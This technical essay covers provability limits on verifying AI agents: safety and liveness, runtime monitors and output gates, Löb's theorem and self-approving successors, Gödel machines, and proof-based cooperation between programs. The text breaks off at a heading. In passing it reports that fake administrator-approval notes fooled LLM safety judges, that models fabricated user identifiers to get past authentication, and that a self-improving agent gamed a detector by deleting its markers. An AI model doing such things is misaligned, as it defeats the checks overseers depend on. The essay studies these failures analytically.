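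A bounded specification covers finitely many cases. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, use the example of a program that must stop within 100 steps. In that time it can read at most 100 input symbols, so simulating it on every possible input of that length proves or refutes that it always stops in time. With two possible symbols there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, about 10³⁰, so the proof may be far too long to write out unless somebody finds a shorter one.

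If an agent refuses its 4,000th bill, a record of its run through that bill proves that it refuses at least one bill. But suppose an agent refuses bill number k exactly when k encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. This agent never refuses a bill, but T cannot prove this, because such a proof would also prove that T is consistent.

A single violation refutes a universal specification, but a true one may be unprovable. For example, a record of one overspent day refutes the claim that the agent keeps to its cap. The searcher, which overspends only if it finds a contradiction in T, does keep to its cap, but T cannot prove that it does.

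The property that an agent replies to every request combines both difficulties. No finite observation can settle whether it holds, because a late reply may still come and past replies don't guarantee the next one. If T is consistent, an agent that replies only after finding a contradiction in T never replies, but T cannot prove this. An agent can also reply to every request without T being able to prove it. For Peano arithmetic, one example is an agent that, before answering the n-th request, follows the Goodstein sequence starting at n until it reaches zero. The agent always answers because every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.

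Logicians write Σ₁ for existence statements, Π₁ for universal statements and Π₂ for statements of the form "for every … there is …". The subscript is the number of alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is", counting only quantifiers with no stated limit on their range. Longer alternations give the higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. According to Arbital's *Arithmetical hierarchy*, observation can verify Σ₁ statements and falsify Π₁ statements.

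### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a program's run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

A set of runs is a safety property if every run outside it has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in the set. The payment cap is a safety property because once the agent has paid 1,001 units in a day, nothing it does later can make the run meet the specification. Another example, from Alpern and Schneider, is first come, first served, which a program permanently violates when it serves a later request before an earlier one.

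A set of runs is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in the set. "Every bill eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because however many bills are waiting, the agent could still answer them all. Termination is another, since a program that has run for a century might stop at the next step.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "keep to the cap and answer every bill". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part consists of all runs whose every finite beginning can be continued to a run in P. The liveness part consists of all runs that are in P or outside the safety part, so a run in both parts must be in P. The second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued to a run in it. If a beginning has no continuation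 in P, all its continuations are outside the safety part and therefore in the liveness part.

Safety and liveness also need different proofs. A safety proof uses a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as "today's total is at most 1,000" for the payment agent. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever. If an agent has 12 bills in its queue, accepts no new ones and settles one at each step, it will have settled them all after 12 steps.

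The claim that a program satisfies a safety property is universal if an algorithm can eventually recognise every finite beginning of a run that already violates the property. The claim is then that no finite series of inputs produces such a beginning. Some safety properties lack such an algorithm. One example is a ban on launching any program that runs forever. This is a safety property because a launch cannot be undone, but an algorithm that eventually recognised every forbidden launch would solve the halting problem. The claim that an agent obeys this ban has the form "for every launch there is a step at which the launched program stops".

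### What a monitor can enforce

A company that cannot prove a program safe may still be able to stop it before it breaks a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that watch a program's steps and end the run when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way. Such a monitor observes only what has happened so far, so it can reject a run only on the basis of a finite beginning. It must also reject a forbidden beginning even if a later step would put it right, because the program might stop before that step. Schneider concludes that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

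His model of a monitor is an automaton that changes state as the program acts. To enforce "send no messages after reading a file", the automaton needs two states, one for before the program first reads a file and one for after. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor ends the run if the program tries to send one.

Some rules depend on more than one possible run of a program. Whether an agent's payments reveal a secret, for example, depends on what it would have paid if the secret had been different, which a monitor cannot determine by watching one run. Hamlen and colleagues show that rewriting a program before it runs can sometimes enforce such a rule. In their example, a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret. The rewritten program receives a listing that omits the file, so it behaves as though the file did not exist. A program that would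 have ignored the file behaves as before, and nobody has to determine whether the original program would have ignored it.

When a program is rewritten to enforce a specification, the new version must always comply, and a program that already complied must keep its behaviour. An output check meets both conditions for a large class of specifications.

### Why an output check loses no compliant behaviour

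Suppose a specification restricts an agent's actions with a test that takes the record of actions so far and a proposed action, always halts, and returns yes or no. Suppose also that the agent may always do nothing, and that doing nothing adds nothing to the record. For any agent p, let C(p) be an agent that runs p and tests each action p proposes. C(p) carries out and records the action if the test returns yes, and does nothing otherwise.

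T proves that C(p) complies for every p, by the same induction as for the payment cap. The record starts empty, and an action enters it only after passing the test.

If p complies by itself, C(p) also does exactly what p would have done, apart from the time the test takes. The first proposal passes because p complies. As long as every proposal has passed, p and its surroundings have exchanged the same actions and inputs as they would have without the check. So p next proposes what it would have proposed anyway, and that passes too.

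Every compliant program therefore has the same behaviour as some program that T can prove compliant, even when incompleteness prevents T from proving the original compliant. For example, T cannot prove that the searcher keeps to its cap, but it can prove that C(searcher) does, and neither program ever pays anything.

This is consistent with Gödel's theorems because the argument that C(p) behaves like p assumes that p complies. T can prove "if the searcher keeps to its cap, C(searcher) behaves the same way", but it cannot prove this without the condition, because it could then prove that the searcher keeps to its cap. A company can therefore be certain that the combined agent is safe without ever learning whether the check was necessary.

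Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that the method extends no further. Ray considers a gate that must decide on each action before an irreversible step, such as a transfer. Some gate enforces a rule without ever interfering with a compliant run if and only if the rule is a safety property and an algorithm can recognise the acceptable beginnings. (This assumes that at least one run complies.)

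The rule must be a safety property. If it weren't, some run would break the rule even though every finite beginning of that run could still be continued in a way that complies. The gate can't block any step of such a run, because the run could still turn out to comply. So it lets every step through, and the rule is broken. Ray's example is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A gate could enforce this by holding each payment back until its confirmation arrived, but if the confirmation were a receipt for the payment, no payment would ever go through.

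A property can be easy to prove and still impossible to enforce by rewriting agents. For example, T can prove every true existence statement of the form "there is a bill that this agent would refuse". But an argument by Hamlen and colleagues, adapted to bills, shows that no rewriting method can both make every agent refuse at least one bill and preserve the refusals of agents that already refuse one.

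Suppose such a method existed. For any agent M, we could write an agent M′ that receives a bill with a number i attached, refuses it if M would refuse that bill within i steps, and otherwise pays it. We could then apply the method to M′ and run the resulting agent on all bills and numbers in parallel until it refuses some bill b with a number j attached. If M refuses any bill, then M′ already complied, so the method preserved its refusals and M refuses b within j steps. We could therefore determine whether M ever refuses a bill by running M on b for j steps, which is impossible because no algorithm can determine this for every M.

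### Conditions for an output check

The test has to be an algorithm that correctly decides the property that matters. One of Ray's rules forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. A program can look up the recipient, but only a fallible judge, such as a language model, can tell whether a text contains personal data. A proof can then establish that the judge approved every email, but the company wanted a proof that no personal data went to anyone not on the list.

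Ray's experiments suggest that the difference is large. When Ray calibrated 23 judges to miss no more than 5 percent of violations, all of them blocked everything. For 8 of 11 judges, adding a short note that claimed an administrator's approval raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points. In live tests with a small judge, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but the gate blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls and the task completion rate fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. Better judges would presumably make fewer errors, but that would still not amount to a proof.

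The specification must also permit some fallback. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce a rule that the program must never stop. Suppose the payment agent must pay 600 units of rent at 23:59 every day. Doing nothing at 23:59 would then violate the specification. The check could pay the rent itself, but only if it has kept 600 units of the cap free, so it must refuse any payment that would take the day's other payments above 400.

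According to Dantas and colleagues, a weakness of several current monitors for language-model agents is that their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. For the simple cap, checking each step is enough to protect the whole endless run, because the agent can always pay nothing. With the rent added, a test that looks only at the current total would let the agent spend 900 units by noon and leave it with no permitted action at 23:59. For complicated rules, there may be no algorithm that can tell which permitted actions lead to such a dead end.

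Checking also takes time. The cap needs one addition and one comparison per payment, and simple blocking rules take milliseconds each, according to Dantas and colleagues. Schneider notes that a monitor which has to respond to every change in a program's state must run at every machine instruction, which can require a great deal of computation. Running the check only for the actions that the rule concerns takes much less. Some decidable tests take too long to be practical, such as one that tries out every program of up to 100 bits before approving a payment.

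Schneider adds that the check must detect every relevant action and that the program must be unable to alter the check or its memory. The check can also fail if it relies on false information. Dantas and colleagues report that language models sometimes get past authentication by making up user identifiers.

With many rules, it also becomes hard to tell whether the rules achieve their purpose. For one deployed-style check, *Tether* (2026) proves in Lean that a policy of 24 rules preserves seven safety invariants. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can determine for every set of rules whether it will ever forbid anything. A gate can still apply such rules one action at a time. The question is decidable for a more limited language that covers spending caps and the withdrawal of permissions.

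### Answers that a theory cannot guarantee

A program is provably total in a theory T if T proves that the program halts with an answer on every input. A function is provably total in T if at least one program that computes it is. For every sound theory T, some computable function is not provably total in T, even though some program for it always halts.

The proof uses a diagonal argument. List T's proofs in order and pick out those whose last line states that some program halts on every whole number. Call these programs p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Now write a program d that does the following when given a number n:

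1. Search the list for pₙ.
2. Run pₙ on the input n.
3. Add 1 to the result and return it.

Since T is sound, every program on the list halts on every input, so d does too. If p₃ returns 17 on input 3, d returns 18 on that input. In the same way, d differs from every pₙ on input n, so no program on the list computes the same function as d. T therefore cannot prove that d always halts, nor that any other program computing the same function does.

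Suppose an agent has to stamp the n-th bill with the number d(n) before answering it. The agent answers every bill, but T cannot prove that it does. Rewriting the agent doesn't help, because incompleteness rules out such a proof in T for every agent that produces the same stamps, not just for some of them.

Adding the axiom that every program on T's list halts on every input gives a stronger theory that can prove d always halts, but this new theory has its own list and diagonal program. The axiom has the form "for every … there is …", and for Peano arithmetic no weaker kind of axiom would work. Proving the searcher safe was easier, because adding the universal statement Con(T) was enough.

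Friedman's *Provably Recursive Functions and Sigma02* (2021) gives a short proof of the well-known fact that adding a true universal axiom to Peano arithmetic produces no new provably total functions. The axiom has the form "f(n) = 0 for every n", where f is easy to compute. If Peano arithmetic with this axiom proves that a program e always halts, we can write a new program that runs e while testing f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. If the new program finds a value other than 0 before e has finished, it returns 0 and stops.

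The axiom is true, so the new program never finds an exception and computes the same function as e. Without assuming the axiom, Peano arithmetic can prove that the new program always halts. If the axiom holds, e halts and so does the new program; otherwise, the new program halts by the time it reaches an exception. Much like an output check, the new program tests for the failure that the proof would otherwise have to rule out.

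A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and finitely many universal statements can be combined into one. So adding every true universal statement to Peano arithmetic as an axiom would give it no new provably total functions. For each agent that keeps to its cap, the extended theory could prove that the agent does so, but it still couldn't prove that an agent using the stamps built from Peano arithmetic's own list always answers.

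These stamps take a very long time to compute. Suppose some program for d's function always finished within g(n) steps, where g is provably total in T. A second program could run the first for g(n) steps and return 0 if it hadn't finished. T could prove that the second program always halts, and it would compute d's function, which is impossible. So given any time limit that is provably total in T, every program for d's function exceeds that limit on some inputs.

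Even weak theories allow time limits longer than any company could wait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, if induction in Peano arithmetic is restricted to Σ₁ statements, the provably total functions are the primitive recursive ones. These are the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. They include 2ⁿ and a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below.

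### Deadlines

The specification "every bill gets an answer within 100 steps" contains a "for every" and a "there is", but it is universal because the "there is" covers at most 100 steps. It is also a safety property, because a missed deadline can be seen at step 101. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a response within a time limit has many characteristics of safety, whereas an eventual response is a classic liveness property.

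An output check can enforce the deadline with a timer. It might give the component that proposes payments 90 steps and refuse the bill if there is no proposal by then, leaving ten steps for the test and the reply. T can prove that this agent answers every bill within 100 steps and keeps to its cap, even if the component would sometimes run forever without the timer.

This works because a refusal counts as an answer. If the agent must instead pay every valid bill on the day it arrives, refusing a bill misses the deadline. When two valid bills of 600 units arrive on the same day, no agent can meet both the deadline and the cap of 1,000 units.

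Whether a monitor can enforce a deadline by stopping the program also depends on whether the deadline is in steps or seconds. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but stopping the program cannot enforce it, because the clock keeps running. If the rule counts the program's steps, stopping the program does enforce it, since no more steps occur, but the person is still waiting. The payment agent's timer avoids this by sending a refusal before the time is up. To convert 100 steps into seconds, the proof has to assume a minimum speed for the computer.

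Requiring an answer by a deadline is stricter than requiring an eventual answer. The timer cuts off an agent that would have given a good answer at step 150, and it leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged only if the agent always answers in time. The company can choose a longer limit, or one that depends on the invoice, such as 1,000 steps per line. The limit can be any function that T proves total. If an agent always answers within such a limit, there is an agent with the same behaviour that T proves will always answer.

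## What agents can prove about themselves, their successors and each other

An agent that can write programs could write its own replacement. If it does only what it can prove safe, it must first prove that the replacement is safe. The most natural argument for its safety fails because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. The same theorem allows programs that read each other's code to cooperate in a game where standard theory predicts they won't.

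### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that contains Peano arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". If T is sound, every statement it proves is true, so □P → P holds for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □P → P only if it can also prove P.

For example, if T could prove that any T-proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be reliable, it could already prove the conjecture. So T can't be used to prove reliability first and leave the search for a proof of the conjecture until later.

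A short proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and let T′ be T with the extra axiom that P is false. Then T′ proves that T does not prove P. T′ also proves that if T does not prove P, then T′ is consistent. So T′ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves P.

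Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's, as Grigoryan (2026) notes in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T is consistent, and T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1.

For any particular text, T can still prove "if this text is a T-proof of P, then P is true". If the text is such a proof, T proves P, and if it isn't, T proves that it isn't. But unless T proves P, it cannot prove the general statement "if there is any T-proof of P, then P is true".

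### Handing over to a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They want proofs because the risk left after testing adds up as an AI rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite had an independent 1 percent chance of a catastrophic mistake, the chance of at least one in 100 rewrites would be about 63 percent. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step. They don't expect a realistic AI to work like their model, but argue that anyone who can't solve the simple version must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI.

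Suppose a parent agent takes an action only after finding a T-proof that the action is safe. One possible action is to start a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The parent might reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

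The parent can confirm the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem T can prove it for an action only if T already proves that action safe. The parent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action the successor might take is safe, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that finds good actions the parent cannot foresee.

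The problem arises even for the payment cap. Suppose the successor pays a bill if it finds a T-proof that the payment is within the cap, and a bill for 1,001 units arrives. If T is consistent, T cannot prove that 1,001 is at most 1,000, so the successor never pays. But like the searcher, the successor would pay if T were inconsistent, so T cannot prove that the successor never pays.

The output check avoids the problem for the cap by comparing the two numbers directly instead of searching for a proof. The obstacle matters when nobody has a finite test for whether an action is safe and the successor has to rely on proofs.

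Limiting the successor to proofs of at most k characters also helps in principle. If there are finitely many possible actions, T can determine which have such a proof and then prove that the successor takes only safe ones. But the parent would have to do all of the successor's work beforehand. Grigoryan lists bounded proofs as a partial solution that fails when deep reasoning is needed.

### Attempts to get round the obstacle

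Changing the criterion for approval can make matters worse. Suppose that, to allow longer chains of proofs, an action counts as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. T can then prove that any action it proves acceptable is acceptable, because this follows from the definition. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves every action acceptable, including a transfer of 1,001 units.

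A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let U₁ be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves about any action is true. A parent using U₁ can approve a successor that acts on T-proofs. U₂ adds the same kind of axioms about U₁, and so on. A parent that starts with U₁₀ can have ten generations of successors, but the last one uses T and cannot approve another in this way. The series can extend beyond all the finite numbers, but every descending path still ends after finitely many steps. Each successor can also prove less than its parent. If T is Peano arithmetic, a parent using U₁ can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, but its successor, which uses T, cannot.

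Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes an ascending series of theories, V₀, V₁, V₂, …, in which each trusts the next. If this trust were unrestricted, V₀ could translate its own proofs into V₁, so trusting V₁ would amount to trusting itself, and by Löb's theorem V₀ would prove everything. The paper therefore lets Vₙ trust Vₙ₊₁ only if n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, the standard set theory. If ZF is consistent, every number meets this condition, so the agents always have a trusted successor. V₀ cannot prove that every number meets it, which blocks the translation. However, V₀ proves that some number fails the condition, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent. This makes V₀ a strange basis for a safety guarantee, because it is unsound if ZF is consistent.

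Another proposal in the paper, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. It adds a constant κ, an unspecified whole number, to the theory. Under a new axiom, if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement, that statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a successor proves an action safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps.

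The new axiom is true whatever value κ has. If κ is 0, the axiom holds trivially. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, so is everything they prove, which is what the new axiom requires when κ is n + 1. We can therefore choose κ as large as we like when reasoning from outside the system. But the agent proves safety only for an unspecified number of steps, and nobody has explained what κ would mean to a real agent.

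Other researchers replaced proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and three co-authors showed that an agent can assign probabilities to statements and be certain of those probabilities to within any margin of error, but not of their exact values. An example is the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the probability were below one half, the agent would be certain of that and would have to give the sentence a probability of 1. If it were above one half, the agent would have to give it 0. Both cases are contradictory, but the agent can give the sentence a probability of exactly one half if it cannot be certain whether that probability is below one half. The result only shows that suitable probabilities exist. No program can compute them, and the paper did not supply a rule for making decisions with them.

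Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. They designed it so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from its probabilities while risking a limited amount. As a result, the algorithm learns to trust its own future probabilities. If it assumes it will later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it gives the statement about 90 percent or more now. This trust develops only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long it takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

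More recent work also relies on approximate trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal note, extends a 2025 theorem about agents that maximise expected utility. According to the theorem, if such an agent knows which actions will be best for its future self, no self-modification looks better to it than staying as it is. The note allows an error of ε in that knowledge and finds that self-modification can look better by at most ε. The agent may therefore still modify itself, and the note adds that the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns.

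### Gödel machines with and without proofs

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It runs a problem-solving program alongside a proof search, which uses axioms describing the machine's hardware, code and environment and the utility it should maximise. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite gives a higher expected utility than carrying on as before.

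Some rewrites are easy to justify in this way, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that always gives the same results. A rewrite is harder to justify when its benefits depend on what the new version will prove later, because the machine would need to trust those proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also think Schmidhuber's criterion for switching is underspecified.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that any such machine misses infinitely many real improvements. The paper scores a program 1 if it eventually prints 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program searches for a contradiction in T and prints 1 if it finds one, and the proposed replacement prints 1 immediately. If T is consistent, the replacement raises the score from 0 to 1, but T cannot prove that the current program scores 0, so the machine rejects the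 replacement.

A developer could avoid this loss by requiring a proof only that the replacement is no worse. T can prove this because no program scores above 1. Some harmless changes would still lack proofs, but safety depends more on the machine never accepting a harmful one.

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests changes to its agents' code instead of proving that they are useful. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has it use a language model to modify its own code. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the score rose from 20 to 50 percent. The system can accept changes that a Gödel machine would have to reject for lack of a proof.

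Tests can also reward the wrong change. In one experiment, the researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce how often its agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code relied on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score is also a poor guide to how much its descendants can improve.

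Moser and colleagues show that such a process can go wrong without any cheating. For example, a program might be able to solve all 100 tasks on a timed test, but too slowly to score any marks. Each rewrite then makes it solve one more task within the time limit and lose the ability to solve another. After 50 rewrites, its score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 100 to 50. Re-testing with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Proofs would not prevent this decline if they established only that each rewrite raised the score on the timed test.

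### Whether safety survives the next rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem on self-modification concerns a fixed rule that turns any program into its next version. The theorem assumes the following:

- What the next version computes depends only on what the current version computes, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
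- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next rewrite will change its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status depends only on what a program computes, and some programs do so while others don't. A program without output keeps its status, for example, but a safe program whose next version is unsafe does not.

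As stated, the theorem does not cover the payment cap, because a program that never outputs anything keeps to its cap. This gap is easy to fix, since the proof only needs one program that keeps its status and one that doesn't.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that even when the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and the paper's example contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a next version that answers no input except possibly 0. Every next version is therefore unsafe, and only the current version's safety is undecidable.

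The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose an agent spends nothing today and tomorrow replaces itself with agent A, which overspends if program M stops on input x. Today's version is plainly safe, but no algorithm can determine for every M and x whether tomorrow's version will be.

The theorem does not cover an agent that accepts a new version only with a T-proof that the new version is safe. If T is sound, a safe version of this agent never has an unsafe successor, so the third assumption fails. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply when the permitted rewrites are restricted enough, but argues that requiring proofs doesn't remove the logical problem because re-certification has "no general guarantee of correctness". T's soundness provides that guarantee. T's incompleteness means only that the agent will have to reject some safe rewrites.

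However, if the proof only has to show that the new version keeps to its cap, that version may no longer require proofs, and then nothing will check its successor. If the proof has to cover all later versions as well, it runs into the Löbian obstacle, because their safety depends on future proofs in T being right.

A requirement that refers to itself avoids both problems: "This version keeps to its cap, and hands over only to programs that T proves to meet this same requirement." Gödel's method for constructing self-referential statements makes this a proper definition. T can prove that a version meets it by examining the code that checks outputs and the code that checks proofs. Anyone who accepts that T is sound can then conclude by induction that every later version keeps to its cap. T cannot draw this conclusion, because if T were inconsistent, it would prove that any program meets the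 requirement.

It is simpler to put the output check where the agent cannot rewrite it, so that one proof in T covers every version of the agent. This is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have lasting certification. The paper treats such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. They do prevent the agent from removing the check, but the component whose output is checked can still become any program.

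Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by a second AI only moves the problem, because a supervisor that can audit a general AI must itself be a general AI that needs auditing. That may be true if the supervisor must work out for itself what an arbitrary program will do. A proof checker has a much easier task, and the checker doesn't need to change when the agent does.

### Programs that read each other's code

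In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can cooperate safely, but it defects if the other program's code differs by even an irrelevant comment. Simulating the other program is more flexible, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish.

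Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots might seem bound to defect, since each is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. In fact they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first, and let □ mean provability in Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic can then reason as follows:

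1. From the programs' code, □B implies A, and □A implies B.
2. Suppose □(A and B). Then □A and □B both hold.
3. By line 1, A and B are both true.
4. So □(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Each FairBot therefore has the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem implies that T cannot prove that its own proofs about safety are reliable, so a parent that reasons in T cannot approve its successor. For the FairBots, however, Peano arithmetic can prove line 4 without assuming that its own proofs are reliable in general, because a proof of cooperation causes the FairBots to cooperate.

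The FairBots can cooperate without being identical or even using the same theory. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" would still cooperate with one using Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent".

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although FairBot would get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

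PrudentBot's second condition requires Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof in Peano arithmetic that DefectBot will cooperate. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one, so Peano arithmetic cannot show that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

### Why their behaviour is decidable

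No program can always determine whether a statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic, so FairBot, as defined, is a logical formula and not a program that anyone could run. However, an algorithm can work out how FairBot will play against any other agent in a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent plays against it or against simpler modal agents.

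The algorithm uses provability logic, which describes how □ behaves and has Löb's theorem as its main principle. It evaluates statements at a series of levels numbered from 0. At any level, □X is true if X is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every □X is true there, just as an inconsistent theory proves everything. A modal agent's choice depends only on statements that begin with □, so the lower levels determine its choice at each level.

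| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot's choice against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect |
| FairBot's choice against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot's choice against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect |

In the first row, FairBot defects from level 1 onwards because DefectBot defects at level 0. In the second row, each FairBot cooperates at every level because the other has cooperated at all the lower ones. The choices always settle after a number of levels computable from the agents' formulas, and the settled choices are the ones the agents actually make. Two of the researchers wrote a program that checks the paper's results.

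Rice's theorem doesn't apply here because its proof needs agents that can run any program M and act on the result, which modal agents cannot do. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself isn't a modal agent, because it can respond differently to two programs that behave alike but are written differently.

None of these agents is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any two modal agents that behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

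### Limited proof searches

A practical FairBot has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a version that tries all proofs of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got the answer wrong or gave an invalid argument for it.

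Let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate when the limit is k. T can prove from their code that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. T then proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k, by Critch's version of Löb's theorem. The theorem's proof uses a statement S(k), which reads "if S(k) has a proof of at most g characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than the number of digits in k but much more slowly than k.

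1. Suppose S(k) has a proof of at most g characters. T can confirm this with another fairly short proof. Combining the two gives a proof of p(k), which still has fewer than k characters if k is large.
2. Since p(k) has a proof within the limit, p(k) is true. This shows that if S(k) has a proof of at most g characters, then p(k) is true, which is what S(k) says. So T has proved S(k) for all large k with one general argument.
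3. Applying the general argument to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. For large k, the resulting proof of S(k) has fewer than g characters, so p(k) is true.

The argument assumes that the formal confirmation in step 1 is not much longer than the proof it confirms, which Critch considers realistic for well-designed proof systems. The argument avoids an endless chain of programs reasoning about each other because S(k) refers directly to its own proof.

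Critch extends the result to programs that are written differently and have different limits on proof length. Two such programs cooperate if each does so whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if both limits are large enough. The limits must also allow extra length for proofs about longer opponents. The theorem shows that a large enough limit exists but does not give a value for it.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check that bounded FairBots cooperate with each other. They also settled an open problem about a match between a bounded FairBot and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The two programs have the same code, except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. In the paper's proof system, swapping the two words throughout a valid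 proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. By the same symmetry, two CupodBots with a large enough proof-length limit defect against each other.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no proofs. Each program usually simulates the other and bases its choice on the result, but has a small chance of acting without a simulation. If this chance is 1 percent, a chain of programs simulating each other ends after about 100 simulations on average. Two programs always cooperate if each cooperates when it skips the simulation and otherwise copies what the other does. Unlike FairBot, such a program has a 1 percent chance of cooperating with an opponent that always defects.

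All these results depend on each program reading the code that its opponent will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues show that the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game if each player can secretly replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any choice the player wants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect.

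## Finite systems and neural networks: decidable in principle, costly in practice

Undecidability proofs rely on programs that can run forever or use unlimited memory. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues therefore propose building only AI systems that always halt, an idea they first proposed in a 2024 preprint. An ordinary feedforward neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, a verifier can run it on each of the 2ᴸ possible inputs and check every output. Melo and colleagues conclude that alignment is decidable "though intractable" for such a network.

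### Halting and bounded inputs

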